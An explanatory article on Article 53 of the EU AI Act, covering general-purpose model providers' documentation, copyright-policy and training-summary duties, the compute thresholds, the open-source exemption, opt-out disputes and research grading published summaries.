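# Article 53 of the EU AI Act: the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model

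## Who must comply, what they must document, and what open-source models are spared

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. Its fifth chapter turns to the models underneath them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different systems; the large language models behind chatbots are the familiar case. Article 53 sets the basic duties of the companies that supply such models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four. A provider must:

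- draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
- put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

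Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

### Which models count

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model depends on whether the model "displays significant generality" and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, provide a rule of thumb. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

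A recital of the Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large amount of training data. The European Commission uses training compute because it combines both into one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It revised the threshold after a public consultation because several of its original reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits that it did not consider representative.

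For many language models, a short formula gives the estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut text. The factor of six reflects roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the model. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model of 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and is above the threshold, though it is less than half the size. The smaller model also takes more compute in two of the Commission's anonymous examples, in which a language model with 3.8 billion parameters takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and one with only 600 million, trained on 36 trillion tokens, takes 1.3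 × 10^23.

Developers may instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. For an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, at a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and half utilisation, the European Commission arrives at about 10^23. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent with either method. With an error that large, the 7-billion-parameter model described above could be over the threshold, because 8.4 × 10^22 plus 30 per cent is 1.09 × 10^23.

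The 10^23 FLOP criterion is only indicative. A model that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, sharpening images or generating music, is outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. A widely capable model is inside it even below 10^23. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

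Few models exceeded the threshold when the guidelines came out. The Stack's news report on the release, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possibly above it.

### Who is the provider

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is located, although a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. A firm that commissions a model from another firm and releases it is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the duties fall on the developer, not the repository's host. When a consortium develops a model, the European Commission expects that the coordinator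 will usually be the provider, but accepts that it may be the consortium itself.

"Placing on the market" means the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This includes offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or programming interface, or inside a chatbot or phone app. The Commission also counts use in a purely internal process that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

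A developer that supplies its model only outside the EU can still owe these duties. If a customer there builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model on the EU market. If it has, the customer becomes the provider and owes the duties for a model that it did not train and may know little about.

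### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often adapt one another's models, usually by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. The European Commission regards the company making the change as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

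By the formula above, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens if the number of parameters stays the same. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that is about 3.7 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens uses 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute and far below the one-third threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as forward-looking. Compute is a rough guide here too, since a short fine-tune can change a model's behaviour substantially, for example by training away its refusals.

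Often the adapter does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a third of the actual training compute is 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but an adapter who does not know this figure must use 3.3 × 10^22, half as much. An adapter can therefore come under the Act with less compute when the developer does not disclose how much it used.

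An adapter that becomes a provider by modifying a model owes the four duties only for that modification. It documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added.

### The dates

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had powers to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers must bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into compliance by 2 August 2027.

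A model released in October 2025, for example, was subject to the transparency and copyright duties from its release, although no regulator could punish a breach for the first ten months. Many accounts get the start date wrong. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, for instance, ties these duties to 2 August 2026, an understandable mistake because that was the Act's general date of application.

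The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to older models even if their provider keeps developing them. It considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and it treats everything the same provider later does to the model as part of the same model. A provider that has kept refining a model from early 2025 can therefore still rely on the later deadline, but a new pre-training run produces a new model that doesn't get the extra time.

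The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act has also caused confusion. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Article 53, its two annexes or its timetable. The only paragraph it changed in the chapter on general-purpose models was Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

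### What providers must write down, and who may read it

Two annexes set the minimum content of the documentation, and Annex XI covers the file for the authorities. The opening line of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an online copy of the text, requires providers to give the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small firm with a modest model can therefore write less than a leading laboratory, though the annex does not specify how much less.

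The file begins with a general description. In the copy published by a German data-protection firm, DATUREX's *Annex XI*, this comprises:

- the tasks that the model should perform and the kinds of AI system that can contain it;
- the acceptable use policies;
- the release date and the methods of distribution;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the type and format of inputs and outputs;
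- the licence.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the file must also describe the training process, the data used for training, testing and validation, the computational resources and the energy consumption. Providers could measure compute and energy in several ways, so Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to set methods that would make the figures comparable and verifiable.

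Annex XII covers the information for downstream providers. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, a law firm's copy, opens much as Annex XI does, with intended tasks, acceptable use and release. The rest serves a different purpose, because a company that wants to put a model into a medical or hiring product has to know where the model fails and has legal duties of its own to meet. The European Commission therefore lists instructions for use, infrastructure needs and integration tools, as well as the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it. The list omits energy and training compute. This matters to anyone who adapts a model, since the one-third test depends on a compute figure that the original developer need not share with them.

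The provider keeps the authorities' file until the AI Office asks for it, and a national authority that needs it for its own supervision must request it through the AI Office. The provider must share the downstream file without waiting for a formal demand. Article 53 extends this duty to companies that intend to integrate the model, so a prospective customer can obtain the file before building anything. The public has no right to see either file, so a journalist, or an author who suspects that a model was trained on their books, has to rely on the training summary.

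The Act protects trade secrets in the information providers give to both authorities and downstream customers. Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to whatever the authorities obtain. Providers must supply information to customers "without prejudice to" intellectual property and trade secrets, but it must still give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and contain every item in Annex XII. The Act does not specify how much detail each item needs, so a developer that wants to protect its data sources has an incentive to answer the item on data origin in a sentence or two. Whether that is enough will depend on what the customer needs to meet its own obligations.

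Providers must document each model separately and keep the documentation current throughout the model's life, including after release and during any later training. The voluntary Code of Practice, which providers may use to show compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form for this information. The form is in the Code's Transparency chapter. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists that chapter as relevant to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, with or without systemic risk.

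### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) lifts both documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, on the reasoning that such releases are already transparent and help research and innovation. Providers of these models outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission explains, a developer can publish all of a model's parameters without revealing what data it was trained on.

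To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must meet conditions on licensing, monetisation and publication. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require people to credit the original developer, or to share the model and any derivatives on comparable terms.

The provider may not charge for any of those rights, and the Commission interprets "charge" broadly. In its view, a provider is charging if the model is free for academics but not for businesses, or if users can access it only on the provider's own website, which shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally counts as charging too. Selling optional support or a premium version alongside a free model does not.

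Finally, the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the learned values that make the model work), and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover capabilities, limitations and the technical means of integration. An exempt provider therefore publishes much of what a downstream provider would otherwise receive privately. The information it can omit is mostly about training, data and energy use.

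A model with openly available weights can still fall outside the open-source exemption. A company might let anyone download a well-documented model free of charge, but require firms with more than 100 million monthly users to negotiate separate licence terms. Nearly everyone could use the model freely, but the company would still owe both sets of documentation. The European Commission lists user thresholds of this kind among the terms that disqualify a licence, along with research-only clauses and bans on redistribution.

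If the same licence had no user threshold but prohibited use in applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, the answer could change. The guidelines permit safety terms that are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. But they also state that a licence should not restrict use except through terms on credit and redistribution. These passages are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether a licence with a long list of forbidden uses would meet the guidelines.

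Models with systemic risk also lose the exemption entirely, however permissive the licence. Training a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the 10^25 threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the provider would have to plan for all four duties. The European Commission notes that the threshold is under review.

A developer that releases its model openly may also still have obligations to customers who build high-risk systems. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the maker of such a system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on what information and technical help the maker needs. Free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose AI models are not.

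### What developers write on Hugging Face

Much of this depends on developers classifying themselves correctly. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs of this on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They gathered the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began, and searched their description pages (cards), discussions and change notes for references to the Act. Two coders labelled every match by hand, agreeing on 96 per cent before discussing the rest. They discarded more than half of the matches, many because "AIA", a search term, is also the code for the Arosi language.

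Of about 4.2 million cards, only 1,394 (0.033 per cent) mentioned the Act, and 1,012 of those belonged to models. Roughly four in five of the 1,394 made a statement about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Owners said that they complied, or that users were responsible, but seldom explained how anyone had met a requirement. Only 41 discussions concerned the Act. Of these, 15 alleged a violation, and a single user had opened ten of those 15.

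The 0.033 per cent figure does not measure compliance. Most uploads to Hugging Face are not general-purpose AI models with a new provider. They include datasets, demos, small models and fine-tunes too light to meet the one-third test. The denominator is in the millions, while Epoch AI counted only a few hundred models in 2025. Article 53 also does not require a card to mention the Act, and a company may keep its copyright policy on its own website. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues caution that a card's mention of the Act, or lack of one, does not prove compliance or a breach. They examined only English text and excluded repositories that restrict access.

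The study is more useful on how developers interpret the rules. In nine model cards, developers claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One argued that their model fell outside the Act because the Act's threshold was 10^23 FLOP. That number appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and a widely capable model below it can still count as general-purpose.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many others stay silent because they assume the open-source exemption covers them, though it probably does not cover a good number of them. Earlier research they cite found that only 37.8 per cent of models on the platform declared a licence in machine-readable form. A developer who publishes weights with no licence has not granted the rights that Article 53(2) requires. Even a developer whose licence grants those rights must still write the copyright policy and the training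 summary.

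## The copyright policy and the right to opt out of AI training

The copyright policy that even open-source developers must write depends on an older law, Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright. A company that trains a model on web pages first has to copy them, and copying normally needs the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the directive lifts that requirement for text and data mining, which the directive defines broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*).

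The exception applies only if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightholder has not reserved its rights. Under Article 4(3), a reservation must be express and take an appropriate form, "such as machine-readable means" for content on the open web. Once a rightholder has opted out, a model provider needs the rightholder's authorisation to mine the work, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* notes. Research organisations have a separate exception in Article 3, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

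Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and obey reservations of rights under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

### A policy does not settle infringement

Article 53 does not determine whether a given act of training infringes copyright. The AI Office supervises the provider's copyright policy. Courts decide on infringement when rightholders sue, and they could rule against a provider that obeyed every opt-out.

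In November 2025, a Munich court found infringement in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had brought the claim. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court distinguished between preparing the training material, analysing it in training, and using the finished model. It concluded that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because memorised lyrics are copies that stay in the model and serve no continuing mining purpose. On that reasoning, it would not matter whether the songwriters had opted out.

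The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on generative AI. In its first such case, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher alleges that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

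On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, delivered his opinion. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises it. Szpunar considers the questions about training inadmissible because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, and because the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. He adds, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training. In his view, a chatbot's answers may infringe if the chatbot bypasses a paywall, or if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

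The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they may not address training. Szpunar cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

### What the Code's copyright chapter requires

Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to writing a single copyright policy, keeping it up to date and assigning responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of the policy but does not require it.

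Signatories may not circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They must also skip sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. This commitment does not cover a new pirate library that no authority has yet recognised as infringing. The law itself may be stricter. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Szpunar's view that lawful access rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.

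For opt-outs, the Code relies mainly on robots.txt, a plain text file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid. Signatories commit to using crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in that file, as quoted in a presentation by the web standards body W3C (2025). They must also follow other suitable machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted or that have gained general agreement through an EU-level process.

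The remaining measures deal with what happens after training. Signatories adopt proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs. This kind of problem arose in Munich, where the dispute concerned text that the model could reproduce. Signatories also prohibit infringing uses in their terms and name a contact point where rightholders can complain electronically. They must deal with complaints within a reasonable time.

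A company that has not signed the Code may choose other measures, but the European Commission stresses that the AI Office supervises all providers under Article 53, whether or not they have signed.

### From a publisher's website to the crawler

A regional newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of AI training can add a rule to its robots.txt file for each AI company's crawler. Its web team has to learn each crawler's name and update the file when a new one appears.

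Opting out should soon become easier. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, published on 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to honour a shared signal. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also plan to support it. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

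Under the proposal described in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), a newspaper can opt out by adding a group of rules addressed to `__usage_ai-training`, as though that were a crawler, and listing the pages it wants to exclude. It can bar the whole site and still allow its press kit. A general rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as a training preference, so most existing files would need a new entry.

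As of 1 November, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not yet honour the signal, and OpenAI said only that it would implement it "in the coming months". Its effect will vary by company. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini retrieves web pages to answer a question. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as an AI opt-out, so a newspaper that still relies on them will lose its opt-out at Microsoft.

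A robots.txt file covers only one website, so an article can still end up in a training set even if every crawler obeys the file. When another site republishes the article, with or without permission, crawlers check that site's file instead. Freelance writers and photographers have even less control, because they often do not run any of the sites that carry their work. The European Commission is finalising a study of a possible remedy, a central registry of opt-outs that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works by their content.

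Older datasets are another gap, because an opt-out added in 2026 does not remove copies made in 2021. The Code's commitment on opt-outs covers only crawling that a signatory does itself or has done on its behalf. It does not cover downloading a dataset from an unrelated organisation, though copyright law still applies to the copies the provider makes. A newspaper may never learn that its articles were copied, since the public summary of training content names only the most heavily scraped domains.

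Finally, the newspaper may have put its objection in the wrong place. Many websites prohibit scraping in their terms of use, in sentences written for human readers. Whether that counts as an opt-out is one of the main disputes over Article 4(3).

### Is a sentence in the terms of use enough?

The leading German case is between the photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a non-profit that compiled a vast dataset of images and captions that AI developers use for training. In 2021 LAION downloaded his photographs from an image website and used software to check whether the captions matched the pictures. The website's terms prohibited automated programs from activities such as indexing and scraping, but did not mention text and data mining.

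On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against Kneschke. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that LAION could rely on the research exception, and also on the general exception because the website's notice was not machine-readable. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The court's test was whether software could interpret the reservation and automatically leave the content out. *LAION Round 2* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, explains that the judges applied this test to the technology of 2021, before language models that could understand such terms were widely available. Open Future doubts that the same notice would fail if judged against 2025 technology. The lower court had already suggested in 2024 that a reservation in prose could qualify because language models can process it.

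Courts elsewhere have also disagreed, in cases that did not involve AI training. A court in Amsterdam required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice, while a Danish court accepted a scraping ban stated in a policy on a web page. Szpunar's position is close to Hamburg's. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

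Rightholders have a good argument that an opt-out written in a website's terms should count. Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive gives machine-readable means only as an example, and Article 53 expects state-of-the-art technology. A company that sells a model for reading contracts will struggle to argue that its crawler cannot read a website's terms. LAION answered that software must find, understand and classify a restriction without risk of error, which requires a shared vocabulary. This objection is serious because a ban on "automated access" could refer to AI training, search engines or both.

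Under the Hamburg test, the same prose opt-out notice could be invalid for a copy made in 2021 and valid for one made in 2026, and nobody can say exactly when that changed. A publisher that has only a prose notice bears the risk that the notice was not yet valid when its work was copied.

### The search for an agreed list

The European Commission has tried to reduce this uncertainty with a list of recognised protocols. It opened a consultation on candidate protocols on 1 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. The original deadline was 9 January 2026, but CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026) gives 23 January as the closing date. The Commission planned to publish a list of the protocols that won general agreement and to review it at least every two years.

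Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, told the Commission that its members had experience with several ways to opt out of AI training besides robots.txt. These included the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed through a W3C community group, and a set of assertions attached to a media file under C2PA, a standard for recording where content comes from.

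A workshop followed on 2 June 2026 (CEPIC, *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). De Champris wrote in *Copyright & AI* (2026), on a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, that it ended in disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second workshop. The list was still pending in early September.

De Champris argues that none of the seven solutions under discussion is fit for purpose. He considers TDMRep redundant and objects that no formal standards body has adopted it. He says metadata inside a file is easy to alter, often gets stripped out and cannot reliably show who owns the work. He would leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF, and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from its workshops.

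Rightholders want more protocols recognised. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asks for recognition of IPTC metadata, the caption and rights information that photographers embed in image files. AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers' organisations, worries that a list could limit which protocols signatories must respect. It says they should respect every protocol that rightholders use.

The industry is right that metadata can be stripped from files, but this is mainly a reason for developers not to treat a missing tag as consent. It is a weaker reason to ignore a tag that is still there, since an embedded tag may be the only reservation left on a photograph that has moved to another website. The risk of false tags is a bigger problem, because anyone can add a reservation to a file they do not own.

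Leaving the work to the IETF is difficult because its working group on AI preferences had largely stalled by late 2025, according to an Open Future piece by a co-editor of the group's draft vocabulary. The October 2026 signal is also a draft, and company support for it is voluntary. Yet both camps have reason to want a standard. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system as balanced but concludes that it needs standardised reservations and clear criteria for their validity.

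### Does the duty cover training outside the EU?

According to W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, Recital 106 of the AI Act means that any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright policy requirement, regardless of where the copying for training takes place. This includes a provider that trains a model in the United States and sells it in Europe.

Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not themselves create duties. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret an article whose wording is open, so this recital's effect depends on whether Article 53(1)(c) leaves room for it.

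One argument for applying the copyright duty to models trained outside the EU is that the duty arises from placing a model on the EU market, and Article 53 contains no exception for training abroad. With such an exception, companies could avoid European opt-outs by moving their servers. The counter-argument is that copyright is territorial. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, so if that law does not govern a copy made in California, the provider can comply without doing anything about that copy. On this view, Recital 106, which applies the duty wherever training takes place, would extend the copyright directive beyond its territory.

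The first reading fits the article better, because it treats respect for opt-outs as a condition of selling in the EU, much like a product rule. Under this reading, the European Commission could act against a provider whose policy ignored opt-outs for training in the United States, but the rightholder might still have no infringement claim in Europe over the copies made there. Szpunar's opinion includes a section on whether EU copyright law can protect against training abroad, but he advises the Court not to decide that part of the case.

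### Parliament's demands and the copyright review

The European Parliament wants lawmakers to settle the matter, and on 10 March 2026 it adopted a non-binding resolution calling the existing framework insufficient. The committee text behind the resolution, Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), describes current opt-outs as often impractical and says that EU copyright rules need to apply wherever training takes place. It proposes a few standard opt-out formats, which the EU's intellectual property office could manage.

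The report goes further on evidence, proposing that providers itemise every protected work they used. If a provider were not fully transparent, courts could, under certain conditions, presume that it had used a work unless it proved otherwise. This would shift the burden of proof to the provider in cases such as Like Company's, in which the publisher could not show that its articles were in the training data.

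In its reply, the European Commission committed to neither the itemised list nor the presumption. It referred to the existing template for training summaries but agreed to explore other ways to give rightholders the information they need. On opt-outs, it pointed to the protocol talks and the registry study. It also promised to look at measures to ease licensing and strengthen enforcement, and said it was preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the mining exceptions.

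On 13 May 2026, in parallel with that review, the Commission began seeking evidence on licensing and enforcement in the generative AI market. According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the Commission is asking whether rightholders have adequate access to information about training data and whether licensing needs further support. A targeted legislative proposal may follow in early 2027. Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it, so providers training models in the meantime have to work with the current opt-out in Article 4(3).

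## The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish. Under Article 53(1)(d), it must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the Commission's template. The template is mandatory, unlike the Code of Practice.

Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. It should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. Most arguments about the summaries concern how far they can help people enforce their rights while limiting technical detail and protecting trade secrets.

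The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The Commission also expects people other than copyright holders to use the summaries. Individuals may want to know whether a company trained on their personal data, and a business may want to check how well the data covers its customers' languages.

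### What a provider must disclose

The template opens with general information: the provider, the model, its release date, the latest date of data collection and the languages in the data. Providers then tick one of three size ranges for each type of content. The boundaries between the ranges are 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens for text, 1 million and 1 billion images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

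These ranges are so wide that the largest text dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and the top range has no upper limit. Maynard, a blogger who collects the published summaries, compared 11 of them and found six in the top range for text, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters.

The next part covers the sources of the data, and the required detail depends on the type of source. Providers must disclose most about datasets that anyone can download for free. They must name and link to every "large" one, meaning one that exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of the same kind, such as text, used in training. If a provider took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would have to name each dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. It can describe the smaller ones in general terms, but it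 may not split a large dataset to get below the threshold.

For data under a commercial licence, a provider need only disclose that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the rightholders already know about the licences because they are parties to the contracts. This reasoning is weaker for a freelance photographer whose picture agency signed the contract. Providers must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.

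A provider must also disclose whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describe those services. If it trained on the output of AI models, it must name any of those models that are on the market. A company could learn from this that a rival had used its model for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A final category covers everything else, such as scanned books and examples written by hired experts.

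In the last part of the template, on data processing, providers describe how they respected opt-outs from text and data mining and what they did to remove illegal content. They do not have to list individual works or disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They also do not have to cover pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

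A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, both on its website and wherever it distributes the model. A provider that keeps training the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each and it names them all. Providers of models that went on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, and may leave gaps if they explain why they could not reasonably recover the information.

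### Which websites a provider must name

The rules on scraped data matter most to publishers. A provider must name its crawlers and describe how they behave, when they collected data and what kinds of website they visited. It must also list the domains from which it took the most content. Large providers must list the top 10 per cent of domains, and small and medium-sized companies the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

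Suppose that a provider's crawler collected training data from 2 million domains:

- A large provider must name 10 per cent of them, or 200,000 domains.
- For a small provider, 5 per cent would be 100,000, so the lower limit of 1,000 applies.

The small provider names one domain in 2,000. The 5 per cent figure affects only crawls of fewer than 20,000 domains, which is very small for a language model. Even the large provider leaves out 1.8 million domains. The ranking is by volume, so these are the sites that contributed the least content, and a local newspaper with a modest archive could easily be among them.

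*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the template leaves unclear whether providers should take the top 10 per cent in the ranking for each type of content or for all types together. The choice could change the list considerably, because video files are far larger than text files and a single ranking by file size would put video sites ahead of most newspapers. The template's only guidance is that the list should be representative across types.

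A bigger gap concerns Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. The domain list covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it, whereas Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. If the provider in the example had downloaded the same 2 million domains from Common Crawl, it would have had to name only the archive, not the domains.

If a domain is not on the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped it and trained on its content.

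### How researchers have graded the summaries

For months, providers published little about their training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models with only a few sentences on the subject, or a single sentence in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries more systematically and devised a way to grade them. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and by January 2026 had found no summaries from them. They found four from smaller developers and Hugging Face. They graded these four and a "data summary card" that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. The card resembled the template, but Microsoft had not labelled it as an Article 53 summary.

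Their method breaks the template into 242 small checks, with separate checks for the provider's name and its contact details, for example. Each check is worth 0, half a point or a full point, multiplied by a weight for importance. The results are combined into two scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can access and understand it).

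Apertus, an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33.3 and 24.5 per cent. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

The scoring method can't explain a gap as large as the one between those two documents, but it might explain smaller differences. One evaluator scored each document and a colleague then verified the result, which is a weaker check than two people scoring independently. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They also counted the template's optional fields as required, to reward providers that volunteer more information, so a company that discloses only what the law requires loses points.

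The scoring can also overrate a provider, because it leaves out checks that do not apply to the model. Bria AI, which reported training its image generator only on licensed data, got 94.7 per cent for usefulness partly because the template requires little about licensed data. No copyright holders took part in the study, so the usefulness score reflects the researchers' own view of what a rightholder could use.

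Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the grading on a public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 the tracker listed 80 summaries, 16 of them still awaiting a grade. Many were published only as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for example, is dated 30 July, three days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

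The large commercial providers mostly get about a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fits this pattern, though some get a C+ for transparency. Google, Mistral and xAI get a C for usefulness. Small developers of open models get the best grades, led by Pleias with an A+ for both.

The lab also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. Whether some of these models lack a summary may depend on whether one published for another model can cover them. OpenAI states that its GPT-6 Astra disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but the Commission wants a shared summary to name each model it covers.

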